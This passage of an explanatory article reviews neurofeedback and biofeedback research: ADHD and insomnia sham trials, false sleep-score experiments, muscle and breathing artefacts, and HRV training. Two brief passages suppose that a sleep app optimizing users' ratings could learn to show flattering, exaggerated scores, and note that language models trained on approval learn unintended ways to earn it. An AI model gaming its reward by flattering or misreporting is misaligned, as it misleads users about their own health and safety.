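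Upper alpha is much further from what a parent notices at home. For a parent to see a benefit, the child has to change the rhythm, the change has to improve attention, and the improvement has to carry over to homework and a noisy dinner table. Changing the rhythm may not even improve attention. In research that Wang and colleagues cite, alpha falls less in children with ADHD than in other children when a task requires attention, so the difference is not simply too much or too little alpha. The game rewarded children for raising upper alpha relative to slower activity, which is not obviously practice at lowering alpha when a task begins.

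The way each trial measured its outcome probably mattered too. He and colleagues timed hundreds of pinches, so they could detect a gain of 30 milliseconds, which no parent would notice. Hope and encouragement also affect parents' ratings, and both groups of children received them. The Hong Kong trial used both kinds of measure on the same children, and only timed tests favoured real feedback.

Better measurement would not necessarily have revealed an improvement in ADHD. The attention test was also computerized, and accuracy on it didn't improve. The gains were in simple, fast responses, as one would expect if the training affected readiness to move more than attention. Muraoka and colleagues chose a simple reaction test for a similar reason. The motor cortex can produce the response without much other processing, so a change there should be easy to see.

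The effect in the beta trial also had to last for much less time. Participants had to pinch two or three seconds after the ball disappeared, whereas parents judged their children's behaviour in everyday life, and again six months later. The basketball experiment compared controlling the ball with watching it in the same session, so it mainly measured a temporary state. A lasting gain would have made people faster in both conditions, so it would not have changed the difference between them. Muraoka and colleagues did test people without feedback after training, but within the same three-hour visit.

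A brain signal's close link to one outcome doesn't guarantee that training it will improve the others a person cares about. In Parkinson's disease, excess beta activity deep in the brain accompanies slow, stiff movement, which makes it an attractive target. In *Subthalamic beta-targeted neurofeedback speeds up movement initiation but increases tremor*, He, Mostofi and colleagues (2020) gave the basketball game to twelve patients who already had electrodes implanted for deep brain stimulation. Reaction times fell from 511 milliseconds when patients watched the ball to 487 when they controlled it.

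Five of the patients had tremor during the experiment. When they suppressed beta, the tremor got worse in seven of the nine hands tested. Two repeated the game the next day, and it increased their tremor even more. The trial had no sham group, so the faster reactions may have come from imagining movement or from extra effort. But it shows how a system that optimized beta and checked only reaction time could appear to succeed while making some patients' tremor worse. The review *Opportunities and challenges for deep brain stimulation electrode-guided neurofeedback for symptom mitigation* concludes that the effect of such training on motor symptoms is still unclear.

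### What personalizing the target fixed

Wang and colleagues seem to have solved the learning problem they set out to address. Most children moved the signal in the intended direction within eight sessions.

Personalization may not explain all of the change. The trial had no group with a fixed alpha target, so it cannot show how much the refitting helped. Wang and colleagues point out that alpha is easier to change than the theta/beta ratio, which may partly reflect a stable trait. The direction of training can also matter a great deal. In Anil, Hall and colleagues' *Bidirectional EEG Neurofeedback of Sensorimotor Beta Oscillations Reveals Asymmetric Modulation* (2026), 13 of 15 healthy adults lowered their beta, but only three raised it.

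Personalization also doesn't explain why the beta trial succeeded where the alpha trial failed, because both used it. The basketball game reset its threshold before every run and trained a band centred on the frequency at which each participant's signal fell most during movement, so the target was at least tied to movement. The aeroplane game found each child's alpha peak at rest, and nothing in the calibration depended on the child's symptoms. The trial also accepted children whether or not their alpha was unusual. Refitting the band located a child's rhythm that day but didn't show whether changing it would help that child.

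A more useful kind of personalization would test the link between signal and outcome in each person before training begins. This could matter even for beta, a promising target. In *Characterising motor and cognitive contributions of cortical beta oscillations*, He, Martin-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that higher beta before a cue was associated with slower reactions in 24 healthy adults. But when Pierrieau and colleagues asked 30 adults to make fast and slow hand movements, beta power did not differ consistently between the two speeds. At the electrodes that best separated the speeds in each person, some people had lower beta during fast movements and others had higher beta. If that variation is real, training everyone to lower beta could slow some people down, even if the software located each person's rhythm precisely.

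## Insomnia: people reported better sleep that recordings did not show

A laboratory can record a night's sleep and compare the recording with the sleeper's own account. There is no close equivalent to this check for parents' ratings of ADHD. *Better than sham?* (Schabus, Griessenberger and colleagues, 2017) reports such a comparison in 25 people with insomnia. The patients complained less about their sleep after brain training, but real feedback helped no more than sham feedback. The sleep recordings showed no improvement after either kind of feedback.

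### A rhythm that rose only during training

The trial trained the sensorimotor rhythm, brain activity at 12 to 15 hertz over the areas that control movement and sense touch. Its use as a treatment goes back to experiments with cats. According to a review by Thibault, Lifshitz and colleagues (2015), *Neurofeedback, Self-Regulation, and Brain Imaging*, researchers used food to train cats to control the rhythm, and the trained cats took longer to have seizures after receiving a drug that causes them. Practitioners later trained the rhythm in people with epilepsy and ADHD.

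Researchers applied the idea to insomnia because sleep spindles, short bursts of brain activity during sleep, are in the same frequency range as the rhythm. If practising the rhythm by day produced more spindles at night, people might sleep better.

In their commentary *Neurofeedback or Neuroplacebo?*, Thibault, Lifshitz and Raz (2017) describe the trial's design. Each patient had 12 sessions of real feedback and 12 of sham, in either order, with three months between the two sets. A needle on a screen turned further as the target activity grew stronger. Neither the patients nor the staff knew which kind of feedback a patient was getting.

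In the sham sessions, the needle still responded to the patient's own brain, but the computer rewarded a different frequency each time, picked at random from between 7 and 20 hertz, excluding the 12-to-15 range. A blog post by the pseudonymous Neurocritic (2017), *Neurofeedback Training For Insomnia No Better Than Sham*, quotes the team as saying this was meant to keep patients equally involved without systematically rewarding any one frequency. As a result, the trial could only test whether the 12-to-15 hertz rhythm mattered. If learning to control any brain rhythm helps people sleep, the sham sessions would have helped too.

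Sensors recorded the patients' brain activity, eye movements, muscle activity and breathing during nine nights in the laboratory. The recordings showed no improvement in sleep quality or spindles.

A later letter, *Reply* (Schabus, 2017), reports that the sensorimotor rhythm rose by 14% to 28% during the training blocks, but minutes after a session ended, activity in that range was no different from before. Practice was supposed to strengthen the rhythm, which would strengthen the spindles and so improve sleep. The plan seems to have failed at the first step, because the increase did not outlast the session.

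Nine of the 25 patients felt that they slept badly, although their recordings showed normal sleep. Their recordings had little room to improve, but separating them from the other patients did not change the results. The 25 patients averaged 65 minutes awake after first falling asleep, so an effective treatment had plenty of room to improve their sleep.

Since every patient got both treatments, the trial cannot show how many would have felt better with neither.

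### The argument over the trial

Thibault and two colleagues took the result as evidence that placebo effects play a central part in neurofeedback, perhaps a larger one than the brain signal. Thomas Fovet and colleagues objected in a letter that a negative result in insomnia cannot be generalised to other uses. They also asked why the same laboratory had found benefits before.

Schabus conceded that the first point was, strictly speaking, correct, but other studies weaken it. A 2015 review by Thibault and colleagues had already counted seven double-blind, sham-controlled studies of EEG neurofeedback, six of which found no difference in behaviour between real and sham neurofeedback. The beta-burst experiment has since succeeded, but its target was much closer to its outcome.

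In Schabus's earlier trial, *Enhancing sleep quality and memory in insomnia using instrumental sensorimotor rhythm conditioning*, patients woke less often and had more deep sleep after real feedback but not after sham, according to a talk summary in the University of Graz's *Vortrag der Steirischen Gesellschaft für Psychologie*. However, the staff knew which feedback was real, and patients got ten blocks of real training but only five of sham. When Schabus reexamined the data, he found signs that patients had felt more social support during the real training. He thinks this should alarm anyone running a neurofeedback study without double-blinding.

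He also offers less damaging explanations. The patients in the later trial were about four years older on average and had worse insomnia, spending 65 minutes awake in the night compared with 37 for those in the earlier trial. Either difference might have made the training less effective. The two trials can't separate these explanations from the effect of better blinding.

Some evidence supports Fovet. In a tiny trial, *An exploratory study on the effects of tele neurofeedback*, nine insomnia patients slept longer in the laboratory after neurofeedback, while eight who had trained with feedback on muscle tension did not. *High‐resolution, relational, resonance‐based, electroencephalic mirroring (HIRREM) improves symptoms and autonomic function* is a more serious challenge. People with insomnia made ten visits to listen to tones. For one group, software set the pitch and timing of the tones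 from the listener's brain activity in real time, while the other group heard random tones. The first group reported fewer symptoms for up to four months and longer sleep in their diaries, and their nervous systems also regulated the heart and circulation better. The groups did not differ in which treatment they thought they were getting, so expectation is not an obvious explanation.

The treatment in that trial differed from Schabus's because listeners did not have to learn anything. The trial's sleep results came from questionnaires and diaries, so they don't establish whether recordings would have shown the same thing.

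The correspondence became heated, and in *The climate of neurofeedback* (2017), Thibault, Lifshitz and Raz accused an "in-group with ideological and financial stakes" of decades of poor research. Such stakes may explain why weak trials are so common, but they don't show whether any particular trial is right.

### Experiments with false sleep scores

If a convincing device can make people feel they slept better, a false reading alone should have the same effect. Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia*, gave 22 people with insomnia a wrist sensor and a bedside display. They told them the sensor would send the display a sleep quality score every morning, but the researchers had fixed the scores in advance. For three mornings, each person saw either a 1 (poor) or a 4 (good). The researchers had dropped the top score of 5 because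 people in a pilot test did not believe it.

The sensor was real, and it recorded about as much sleep before bad scores (7.2 hours) as before good ones (7.3 hours). Yet people felt sleepier after a bad score and had more thoughts such as "I can't cope today". They also checked themselves more for signs of tiredness and did more to protect themselves from it, such as napping or cancelling plans.

In *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, Draganich and Erdal (2014) tested whether a false reading could also change people's abilities. They gave 50 students a five-minute lesson on REM sleep, the stage in which most vivid dreams occur. The students were told that people who get less than 20% REM tend to do worse on tests of learning and memory, and that people who get more than 25% tend to do better. They then wore sensors that could supposedly work out the previous night's REM from their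 pulse and brain waves. They watched their own EEG for five minutes and saw the experimenter calculate a figure of 16.2% or 28.7% on a fake spreadsheet.

The students then took a stressful arithmetic test. A recorded voice read out a digit every 1.6 seconds, and they had to add each digit to the one before it. Students who had been told they slept badly got far fewer sums right. Their own sense of how deeply they had slept made no difference to their scores.

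The experimenter knew who had received which figure and might have encouraged some students more than others. In a second experiment, with 114 students, a different person gave the tests without knowing the figures. Two of the four groups received false readings, and the others served as controls.

| Test | Average score when told "below average" sleep | Average score when told "above average" sleep |
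|---|---|---|
| Sums, first experiment | 22.1 | 34.8 |
| Sums, second experiment | 26.2 | 32.2 |
| Listing words by first letter | 43.9 | 51.0 |
| Matching symbols to digits | 59.8 | 64.2 (not significant) |
| Repeating digits | 7.1 | 7.3 (not significant) |

*Scores from Draganich and Erdal. All but the first row come from the second experiment.*

With the blinded tester, the gap in scores on the sums shrank from about 2 standard deviations to 0.8, which is still large but suggests that the experimenter had contributed to the effect. It is unclear whether good news raised scores or bad news lowered them. Draganich and Erdal tried to answer this by comparing the scores with published norms for adults, but students at one American college may not resemble those adults.

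Sleep researchers quoted by PsyPost in *Think positively about sleep by all means* see many flaws in the study. They note that sleep loss also affects stress hormones, metabolism and immunity, and nothing in the experiment suggests that showing people favorable sleep data would reverse those effects.

Later experiments varied the design. Gavriloff and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that showed a made-up report of either good or bad sleep when they got up. By evening, people told they had slept badly felt 0.79 standard deviations less alert and 0.55 sleepier than those told they had slept well. On a reaction-time test, the groups differed by only 0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

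This result does not necessarily contradict the student experiment. The students took a hard test minutes after hearing that poor sleepers do badly on such tests, and anxiety or giving up could have lowered their scores. Those feelings are less likely to affect a simple reaction test taken hours later. With 63 people, the study could also have missed a difference of up to about half a standard deviation. Still, the watch clearly changed how alert people felt more than it changed their measured alertness.

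A single false sleep score may not affect people who sleep well. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, emailed healthy sleepers either a green smiling face with a score of 92 out of 100 or a red unhappy face with a score of 22. Among the 46 people with complete data, the two groups did not differ over the following week in how they said they slept or how much their minds raced at bedtime. The study did not measure how people felt on the day they received the score. Robson and colleagues suggest that repeated scores, or scores from a device, might have more effect.

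These experiments suggest that software that optimizes how people say they feel could raise their ratings without improving their sleep. For example, a sleep app might choose which score to show each morning and learn from the user's alertness rating that evening. Flattering scores would probably produce better ratings, so the app could learn to exaggerate without anyone programming it to deceive. Its users would feel more alert without necessarily reacting any faster, which matters if they drive to work.

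### Why a convincing device changes how people feel

Expectation is the most familiar mechanism. A person who expects to feel rested may worry less and try harder, and so do better. Expecting to feel bad can also make someone feel bad, which is called a nocebo effect. Draganich and Erdal suggest that past experience may contribute too. Someone who has often felt foggy after a bad night may start to feel foggy when told they slept badly.

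Attention strengthens the effect. Most days include some yawning and some energy, and a sleep score influences which of them a person notices. Semler and Harvey describe a vicious circle in which a person who believes they slept badly looks for heavy eyes and sore muscles, finds them and takes them as proof. They rest more and do less, so they never discover that they could have coped. A good score or a course of treatment may start the same process in the other direction. However, some people become preoccupied with their sleep trackers.

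Care from staff may matter as much as the machine. Schabus and colleagues attribute their patients' improvement to trust, care and empathy from the experimenters. People who have had insomnia for years get regular appointments with staff who take the problem seriously.

The technology itself may also strengthen the placebo effect. Thibault, Lifshitz and Raz note that placebo injections work better than placebo pills, and expensive pills better than cheap ones. Neurofeedback combines many sessions, close involvement and impressive equipment, and they call it a "superplacebo", a placebo that neither the practitioner nor the patient recognises as one. The students' fake REM reading drew similar authority from live brain waves and a page of charts.

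Trust in the device can also change the signal. Gevensleben, Schmiedeke and colleagues (2020, *Yes, I can*) gave 22 children with ADHD two sessions of real neurofeedback, but warned some of them that the bars on the screen might be moving at random. Only the children who were not warned raised their beta activity. The study was small, and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = .08). If the result is replicated, it would support the complaint that telling participants about a sham group can weaken the real treatment.

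### Is relief without better sleep worth having?

There is a fairly good case that people with insomnia benefit from feeling that they sleep better, even when recordings show no improvement. People seek help because they feel they sleep badly and can't function the next day, and by that standard Schabus's patients got some of the relief they wanted. Recordings are also an incomplete measure of insomnia. Semler and Harvey note that most studies find no difference between people with insomnia and good sleepers on tests of mental performance. More recent research, which AlphaGalileo describes in *Wake perception during sleep is common and healthy*, suggests that the body's regulation of sleep is often intact in insomnia, and that the complaints develop through thoughts, emotions and habits. For patients whose sleep regulation is intact, worrying less about sleep may be a large part of the cure.

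Thibault and his co-authors are critical of neurofeedback, but they accept that some patients may benefit more from its placebo effects than from the other treatments available. They want researchers to find out which parts of the experience help and make better use of them.

The price is harder to defend. According to Neurocritic, a typical course takes 20 to 30 sessions and costs $2,000 to $3,000. Thibault, quoted in McGill University's *Are EEG neurofeedback benefits due to placebo effects*, says patients spend up to six months on it. In Schabus's trial, however, control over the rhythm seemed to level off after a few sessions. As with ADHD, a clinic could offer the encouragement without the EEG, probably for less money.

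A patient who feels better may also stop looking for help. Schabus and colleagues say neurofeedback cannot be recommended in place of the standard treatment, cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, which works on the thoughts and habits that keep people awake. Patients who really were awake for an hour a night felt better, but they still lost that sleep, and its effects on their health remained. Sometimes the cause is another illness, such as sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing. Neurocritic criticises Neurocore, an American chain, for offering to identify the cause of a client's insomnia from brain waves and heart rate without a clinical sleep study, which could reveal apnoea.

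A patient's false belief about why they improved can outlast the treatment. Someone who credits the training may conclude that a faulty brain rhythm was keeping them awake, and pay to have it corrected again after the next run of bad nights. Companies can also misjudge why users improved. *Evaluation of the URGOnight Tele-neurofeedback Device* (Krepel, Egtberts and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of a home device that trains the sensorimotor rhythm. All 37 participants had sleep problems and knew that the feedback was real. The research team's affiliations included UrgoTech, which makes the device. The study had no sham group, so UrgoTech could not tell from any improvement whether a better sensor would help anyone sleep.

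## Muscle tension and breathing as shortcuts to the reward

The insomnia patients raised their sensorimotor rhythm during training, but their sleep did not improve. In other experiments, the reading rose but the brain activity it was supposed to measure probably did not. The feedback in those experiments mixed brain activity with a signal from elsewhere in the body, and some people learned to change that signal.

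### The men who tensed their muscles

*Beware* (2017) describes an experiment in Warsaw with 32 male students. For 14 of them, the computer rewarded beta activity between 15 and 22 hertz, a common target in training meant to improve attention. When beta rose, four green dots moved towards the centre of a shooting target. The researchers combined the other 18 students into one comparison group, though six of them had to lower beta and twelve received sham feedback.

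Each student had eight half-hour sessions with professional neurofeedback trainers, who stepped in when they noticed too much movement. Nobody gave the students a strategy. They tried solving logic puzzles, picturing places and singing songs in their heads.

Seven of the 14 men rewarded for beta tensed their muscles. Their beta readings rose by about one standard deviation between the first and last three-minute blocks of a session. Activity from 22 to 45 hertz, which earned no reward, rose by the same amount, as expected if the signal came from muscle. The other seven showed no specific rise in beta and did no better than the comparison group. Only one man in the comparison group clearly had similar muscle activity, and his did not change systematically during the sessions.

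If the researchers had overlooked the muscle activity, they would have reported that the training raised beta. Comparing the real group with the sham group would not have revealed the mistake. Tensing didn't affect the dots in the sham version, so those students had no reason to learn it, and the real group would still have scored higher. A sham comparison can show that people learned something from the feedback, but not which part of the signal they learned to control.

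The problem did not show up in anyone's satisfaction with the training either. The trainers and, on the whole, the students thought it worked. The comparison group rated the training's effectiveness at 4.2 out of 5. Among the 14 men rewarded for beta, the seven who tensed their muscles rated it 3.3 and the other seven rated it 3.0, the middle of the scale. Thirteen of the 18 men in the comparison group said the training had helped them outside the sessions, compared with four of the 14 rewarded for beta.

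When the researchers asked about strategies afterwards, four of the seven men who had used their muscles mentioned changing muscle tension. The other three either had not noticed or did not say. The four who knew were not necessarily cheating, because a student left to find his own method may reasonably think that stiffening his neck is a valid one if it brings the dots together.

### Why the software missed it

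Contracting muscles produce electrical signals, mostly between 20 and 150 hertz, a range that overlaps the upper part of the beta band. The muscles that clench the jaw and wrinkle the forehead lie close to the electrodes, whereas the brain's signal has to pass through the skull. According to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an expert review, muscle activity between 20 and 100 hertz can be 10 to 200 times larger than brain activity.

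Scalp recordings pick up some muscle activity even when a person sits still. Pope, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings*, compared recordings from six volunteers before and after a drug completely paralysed them. Beta power was about twice as high before the paralysis, so muscle probably supplied around half of the ordinary beta reading. Theta differed only slightly. This is a problem for ADHD training that rewards a lower theta/beta ratio, because a child who tenses their jaw should raise beta more than theta and so earn the reward.

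The Warsaw team cleaned its data with software that discarded any second of recording in which the voltage was more than about five standard deviations from normal. It also discarded any three-minute block in which activity from 22 to 45 hertz was more than three standard deviations from that man's average. The software removed only 3% of the data. These rules can catch a cough or a sudden clench, but a man who tenses his muscles for most of the training raises his average and makes large swings look normal.

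The researchers discovered the problem in the raw recordings. Three judges then sorted the participants by eye, and two statistical methods that used only the activity from 22 to 45 hertz sorted 31 of the 32 men the same way. Comparing participants with other people made the muscle activity easy to find.

Training that rewards alpha is less exposed to this problem because muscle activity affects alpha much less, but alpha can rise without any skill. In the double-blind experiment reported in *Alpha power increases spontaneously during a neurofeedback session* (2026), alpha rose with both real and sham feedback, perhaps because people got tired and their minds wandered.

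### Breathing in the scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Breathing also changes blood oxygen in the brain. When someone pauses between breaths, carbon dioxide builds up, which widens the brain's blood vessels and increases blood flow.

Uneven breathing is a particular problem when the feedback shows connectivity, meaning how closely the signals from different brain regions rise and fall together. It makes the signal rise and fall across much of the brain at once, so two regions can appear to be working together when breathing is only changing the blood flow in both.

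Weiss, Zamoscik and colleagues (2020), in *Just a very expensive breathing training?*, encountered this problem in a yoked-control trial of 38 healthy adults. They hoped eventually to treat schizophrenia, which often involves weak connectivity between the front of the brain and the striatum, a structure deep inside the brain. Participants tried to raise this connectivity while watching an on-screen thermometer that showed its level over roughly the last 50 seconds.

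Connectivity was higher with real feedback than with sham feedback in the first training run (p = .04), but not in the second run or in a later run without feedback.

The researchers also recorded breathing with a belt around each participant's chest. Connectivity was higher in people who breathed more slowly and in people whose pauses between breaths varied more in length. Changes in the regularity of the pauses from the resting scan to the first training run correlated with changes in connectivity at 0.76. The pauses also became more irregular with real feedback than with sham (p = .045), as they might if some participants had discovered that they could raise the thermometer by changing their breathing.

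Weiss and colleagues found a strong association between breathing and the reward signal, which creates a risk that people will learn to change their breathing to get the reward. They did not show that anyone did so, deliberately or otherwise, so the evidence is weaker than in the Warsaw study. They had not planned these analyses in advance, did not correct for the number of tests, and say that one session is too little to establish a training effect. The change in breathing from the first training run to the second did not differ significantly between the groups. However, they cite an earlier experiment in which participants said they had changed their breathing to control the feedback.

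Breathing is also linked to real brain activity, so it may be more than a nuisance signal here. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that breathing might influence this network, or that another brain region might control both.

The researchers tried two corrections. The first used the chest belt and a pulse sensor to estimate the effects of breathing and heartbeat, then subtracted them. This made almost no difference. Connectivity still had a correlation of −0.45 with breathing rate and 0.61 with the irregularity of the pauses.

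The second correction, called global signal regression, removed any changes that tracked the average signal across the brain's grey matter, on the assumption that a change appearing everywhere at once is probably not the activity of one network. Both correlations fell almost to zero. The advantage of real feedback also shrank and was no longer significant (p = .14). The advantage may have come from breathing, or the correction may have removed real brain activity as well. The second possibility matters for the patients the researchers hoped to treat, because schizophrenia may alter the average signal.

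### The most controllable component wins

*Beware* explains the muscle result by a general principle that when feedback comes from a mixed signal, learning will probably favour the component people can control most easily. Suppose brain and muscle each supply half of a beta reading, and the reward requires the total to rise by 20%. A 40% increase in either half would be enough. Almost anyone can raise the muscle half by clenching their teeth, but few people know how to raise the brain half by 40%.

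Muscle tension can become a shortcut to the reward without anyone intending it, because reinforcement can work on muscle tension as well as on brain activity. The Warsaw trainers also kept adjusting the threshold so that rewards stayed about equally frequent. A man who earned more rewards by tensing would soon have had to tense harder, which may be why muscle activity climbed during the sessions. Language models trained on users' approval can also learn unintended ways to earn it.

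The review *Are treatment effects of neurofeedback training in children with ADHD related to …* describes children who did not learn to regulate their brain activity but steadily improved at controlling muscle artefacts. They learned the easier skill of sitting still, which their parents may have valued more than regulating brain activity.

The rule is a tendency, and some people get past the shortcut. *Brain-computer interface (BCI) operation* (McFarland, Sarnacki and colleagues, 2004) reports on seven people learning to steer a cursor with a brain rhythm. Three controlled the rhythm almost from the start. Two others hit the target 78% and 68% of the time in their first session, compared with 50% by chance, but apparently did it with their muscles. They never learned to use the brain rhythm, and by the tenth session their scores had fallen to 58% and 48%.

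The remaining two also tensed their muscles early on, but mostly on attempts that missed, perhaps out of frustration. As they learned to control the rhythm, the tension faded and their scores rose to 96% and 80%. The researchers had encouraged users to relax whenever the recordings showed muscle activity, which may have helped. The study shows that an early score above chance can come from muscle tension or from control of the rhythm, but it cannot show how common each pattern is, because McFarland and colleagues chose some of the seven users as examples.

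A shortcut can even be a better route to the goal. *Beware* cites experiments in which feedback on muscle tension raised alpha at least as well as direct feedback on alpha did. In one of them, participants found the muscle feedback easier, and their heart and breathing rates suggested that they had relaxed. If the aim is relaxation, training the muscles works just as well. But the Warsaw training was meant to improve attention, and there is little reason to expect tensing the neck to do that.

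### Can the shortcut be closed?

The obvious first step is to record the unwanted signal. With separate sensors on the face or neck, a system can withhold the reward whenever the muscles are too active. *Beware* describes this as the most precise method, but it takes more equipment and preparation. In fMRI, a chest belt can record breathing, and without one Weiss and colleagues might never have noticed the association.

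Many researchers seem not to correct for breathing or heartbeat. *Quality and denoising in real‐time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback* (Heunis, Lamerichs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 128 studies and found that two thirds reported no such correction, although some may have made one without mentioning it.

Software cannot always remove an interfering signal, even when that signal has been recorded, as the failure of the first breathing correction shows. Pope and colleagues found that no cleaning method fully removed muscle activity from ordinary EEG. The best method came close when they combined it with a calculation that isolates activity directly beneath each electrode, but they had more than 100 electrodes, while the Warsaw system trained people with four.

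Neurofeedback also has to remove the unwanted signal before the person sees the result. In fMRI, the software usually has one to three seconds to do this and can use only the data collected so far. *Neurofeedback for Management of Musculoskeletal Pain*, a recent trial, left out live artefact removal because the usual methods require too much computing. It relied on instructions and monitoring instead, much as the Warsaw trainers had.

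*Feasibility of training the dorsolateral prefrontal-striatal network by real-time fMRI neurofeedback* (Weiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested global signal regression during live feedback, with 40 people over three days. Without correction, breathing was associated with connectivity in 21 of 28 checks. Eight significant associations remained in the corrected live feedback, so the correction reduced the shortcut but did not eliminate it. In the last training run, connectivity was half a standard deviation higher with real feedback than with sham, but chance could explain the difference (p = .066). The trial was too small to show whether the network can be trained when breathing has less effect on the feedback.

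Another remedy is to penalize the unwanted signal. Many systems stop giving rewards when the voltage passes a fixed limit, often 100 to 120 microvolts. The Warsaw students could control the dots with muscle activity of 70 microvolts or less, so such a limit would not have stopped them. A lower limit, set for each person and device, would help, but a person could still learn to tense just below it.

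A system can reward people for raising beta activity while keeping higher frequencies down. This reduces the reward for tensing muscles, but neighbouring bands of brain activity tend to rise and fall together, so the system may also penalize the change the training is supposed to teach.

In *On the Efficiency of Individualized Theta/Beta Ratio Neurofeedback* (2018), some children with ADHD trained with personalized frequency bands and also learned to control forehead tension. The training had a stronger effect on symptoms six months later only in this group. These children may have benefited from learning to relax rather than from a cleaner brain signal.

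Researchers can also check afterwards whether muscle activity could explain the results. *Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface* tested how well muscle recordings alone could identify the syllable a person was imagining, and whether this improved with training. Such a check can expose a false success, but it can't undo what a participant has already learned from, for example, clenching their jaw. Anil and colleagues removed noisy trials by hand before analysing their beta experiment, but people had already received feedback during those trials.

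Sometimes it makes more sense to train breathing directly than to treat it as a nuisance. Weiss and colleagues point out that a scanner is probably too expensive for giving feedback on a signal so closely tied to breathing, which cheaper equipment can measure directly. In heart rate variability training, people are meant to change the signal by breathing slowly.

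## Heart rate variability training and slow breathing

Heart rate variability (HRV) training is the strongest case for biofeedback. Most people can change their HRV within minutes, and physiologists can largely explain why. Trainees often feel better than people on a waiting list, but it is much less clear that the sensor is necessary.

### Why six breaths a minute enlarges the swings

The heart speeds up slightly when a person breathes in and slows down when they breathe out. Siebieszuk, Płoński and Baranowski (2025), in *Breathwork for Chronic Stress and Mental Health*, explain that the vagus nerve, which slows the heart, is less active during the in-breath and more active during the out-breath. Slow breathing makes this change in heart rate larger, partly because a long out-breath gives the nerve time to take full effect.

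Blood pressure control produces another rhythm. When sensors in the artery walls detect a rise in pressure, the baroreflex slows the heart, which brings the pressure down. When pressure falls, the reflex speeds the heart up. The blood vessels take a few seconds to respond, so each correction comes late and overshoots. This creates a wave in heart rate and blood pressure that repeats about every ten seconds and normally fades.

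At six breaths a minute, each breath also lasts ten seconds. Each breath then pushes the heart rate in the direction it was already going, like a parent pushing a swing at the right moment, so the wave in heart rate grows instead of fading. Physiologists call this resonance. At other paces, some of the pushes come at the wrong moment, so the heart rate rises and falls less.

The best breathing pace varies slightly from person to person. In *Resonance frequency versus fixed 0.1 Hz breathing in HRV biofeedback*, Sumińska, Rynkiewicz and Szulczewski (2026) had people breathe for two minutes at each of six paces, from 7 to 4.5 breaths a minute, and chose the pace that produced the strongest slow swings in each person's heart rate. In a training session, people breathe in time with a moving guide while they watch live traces of their heart rate and breathing.

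### Higher HRV in a frightening game

A common measure of HRV is the standard deviation of the gaps between heartbeats, so larger swings in heart rate raise it. Suppose Anna's heart rate swings smoothly between 68 and 72 beats a minute as she breathes. The gaps range from 833 to 882 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 17. When she slows her breathing, her heart rate swings between 60 and 80, and the gaps range from 750 to 1,000 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 88. Her HRV is now five times as high, but she may be just as worried about her rent as before.

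Steady, slow breathing can also produce a high score on a training device whether or not the person is calm. Saito, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback Training on Anxiety Reduction*, used a commercial device that finds the strongest rhythm in the heart-rate trace and divides its power by the power of everything else. If that rhythm supplies 80% of the power, the score is 80 divided by 20, or 4.

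*Using a virtual reality game to train biofeedback‐based regulation under stress conditions* (Daniel‐Watanabe, Cook and colleagues, 2024) shows that people can have the same HRV when they feel calm and when they feel stressed. Healthy adults learned to breathe four times a minute while sitting in a virtual boat on a quiet sea, then entered a virtual dungeon where a blindfolded creature hunted them by the sound of their heartbeat. On a ten-point stress scale, they rated the boat 1.4 and the dungeon 5.6. Their HRV, adjusted for heart rate, was 11.7 in both places, up from 8.8 at rest. Software that received only this HRV measure could not have distinguished the boat from the dungeon, which is a problem for any stress score that relies heavily on HRV.

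A second experiment compared 27 people who had trained in the boat with 27 who had not. In the dungeon, the trained group breathed more slowly and had higher HRV (p = .008), as the researchers intended. But the trained group also rated the experience as more stressful, at 6.8 on average compared with 5.4 in the untrained group (p = .006).

Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the dungeon felt like a test to the trained group, who knew the researchers wanted to see whether they could apply what they had learned. Maya Ackerman's headband similarly made her anxious about reaching the birdsong. If the developers had judged the game by HRV alone, they would have concluded that the training made the dungeon less stressful.

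### Favourable trials, mostly against waiting lists

The largest pooled estimate comes from a 2017 meta-analysis by Goessl and colleagues. *Effects of a brief resonance frequency breathing intervention on heart rate variability* (Spizzirri and Buchanan, 2026) reports that, in this meta-analysis, self-reported stress and anxiety fell by 0.81 standard deviations over the course of HRV biofeedback, and the advantage over control groups was 0.83. Both effects are large. However, Saito and colleagues warn that earlier HRV biofeedback studies may have misjudged the effects of training because they used passive control groups, in which people did no comparable exercise.

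Lehrer, Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback Improves Emotional and Physical Health and Performance*, pooled 58 randomized trials and counted every outcome, from depression to athletic performance. They found a small to moderate benefit, with the largest effects on anxiety, depression, anger and performance. The benefit was significant against both inactive and active controls, though larger against inactive ones. This is the best pooled evidence that the training offers more than the passage of time. The number of sessions made no significant difference, which is a little surprising if the benefit comes from gradually strengthening a reflex.

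A more recent meta-analysis, *Efficacy and Methodology of Remote Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback Interventions* (Vann-Adibe, Tsui and colleagues, 2025), is less favourable. It reviewed 18 studies in which people practised at home with a sensor. The control groups were on a waiting list or received their usual care. Biofeedback reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations and raised HRV by 0.44, but had no significant effect on stress or anxiety.

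Even the result for depression, which came from ten studies, became non-significant if any one of four particular studies was removed. About 17% of people in the biofeedback groups dropped out, compared with 8% in the control groups, so the sensor did not obviously keep people involved.

*Physiological adaptation during heart rate variability biofeedback in young adults* (Panayotova and Velikova, 2026) shows why a control group matters. Among students who trained twice a week for about three months, self-reported stress, anxiety and depression fell by 1.28 to 1.86 standard deviations. These are very large effects, but the differences between the trained students and the comparison group narrowed. Improvements of at least 20% were still more common with biofeedback, so the training may have helped, though by much less than the before-and-after figures suggest.

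### A placebo made of faster breathing

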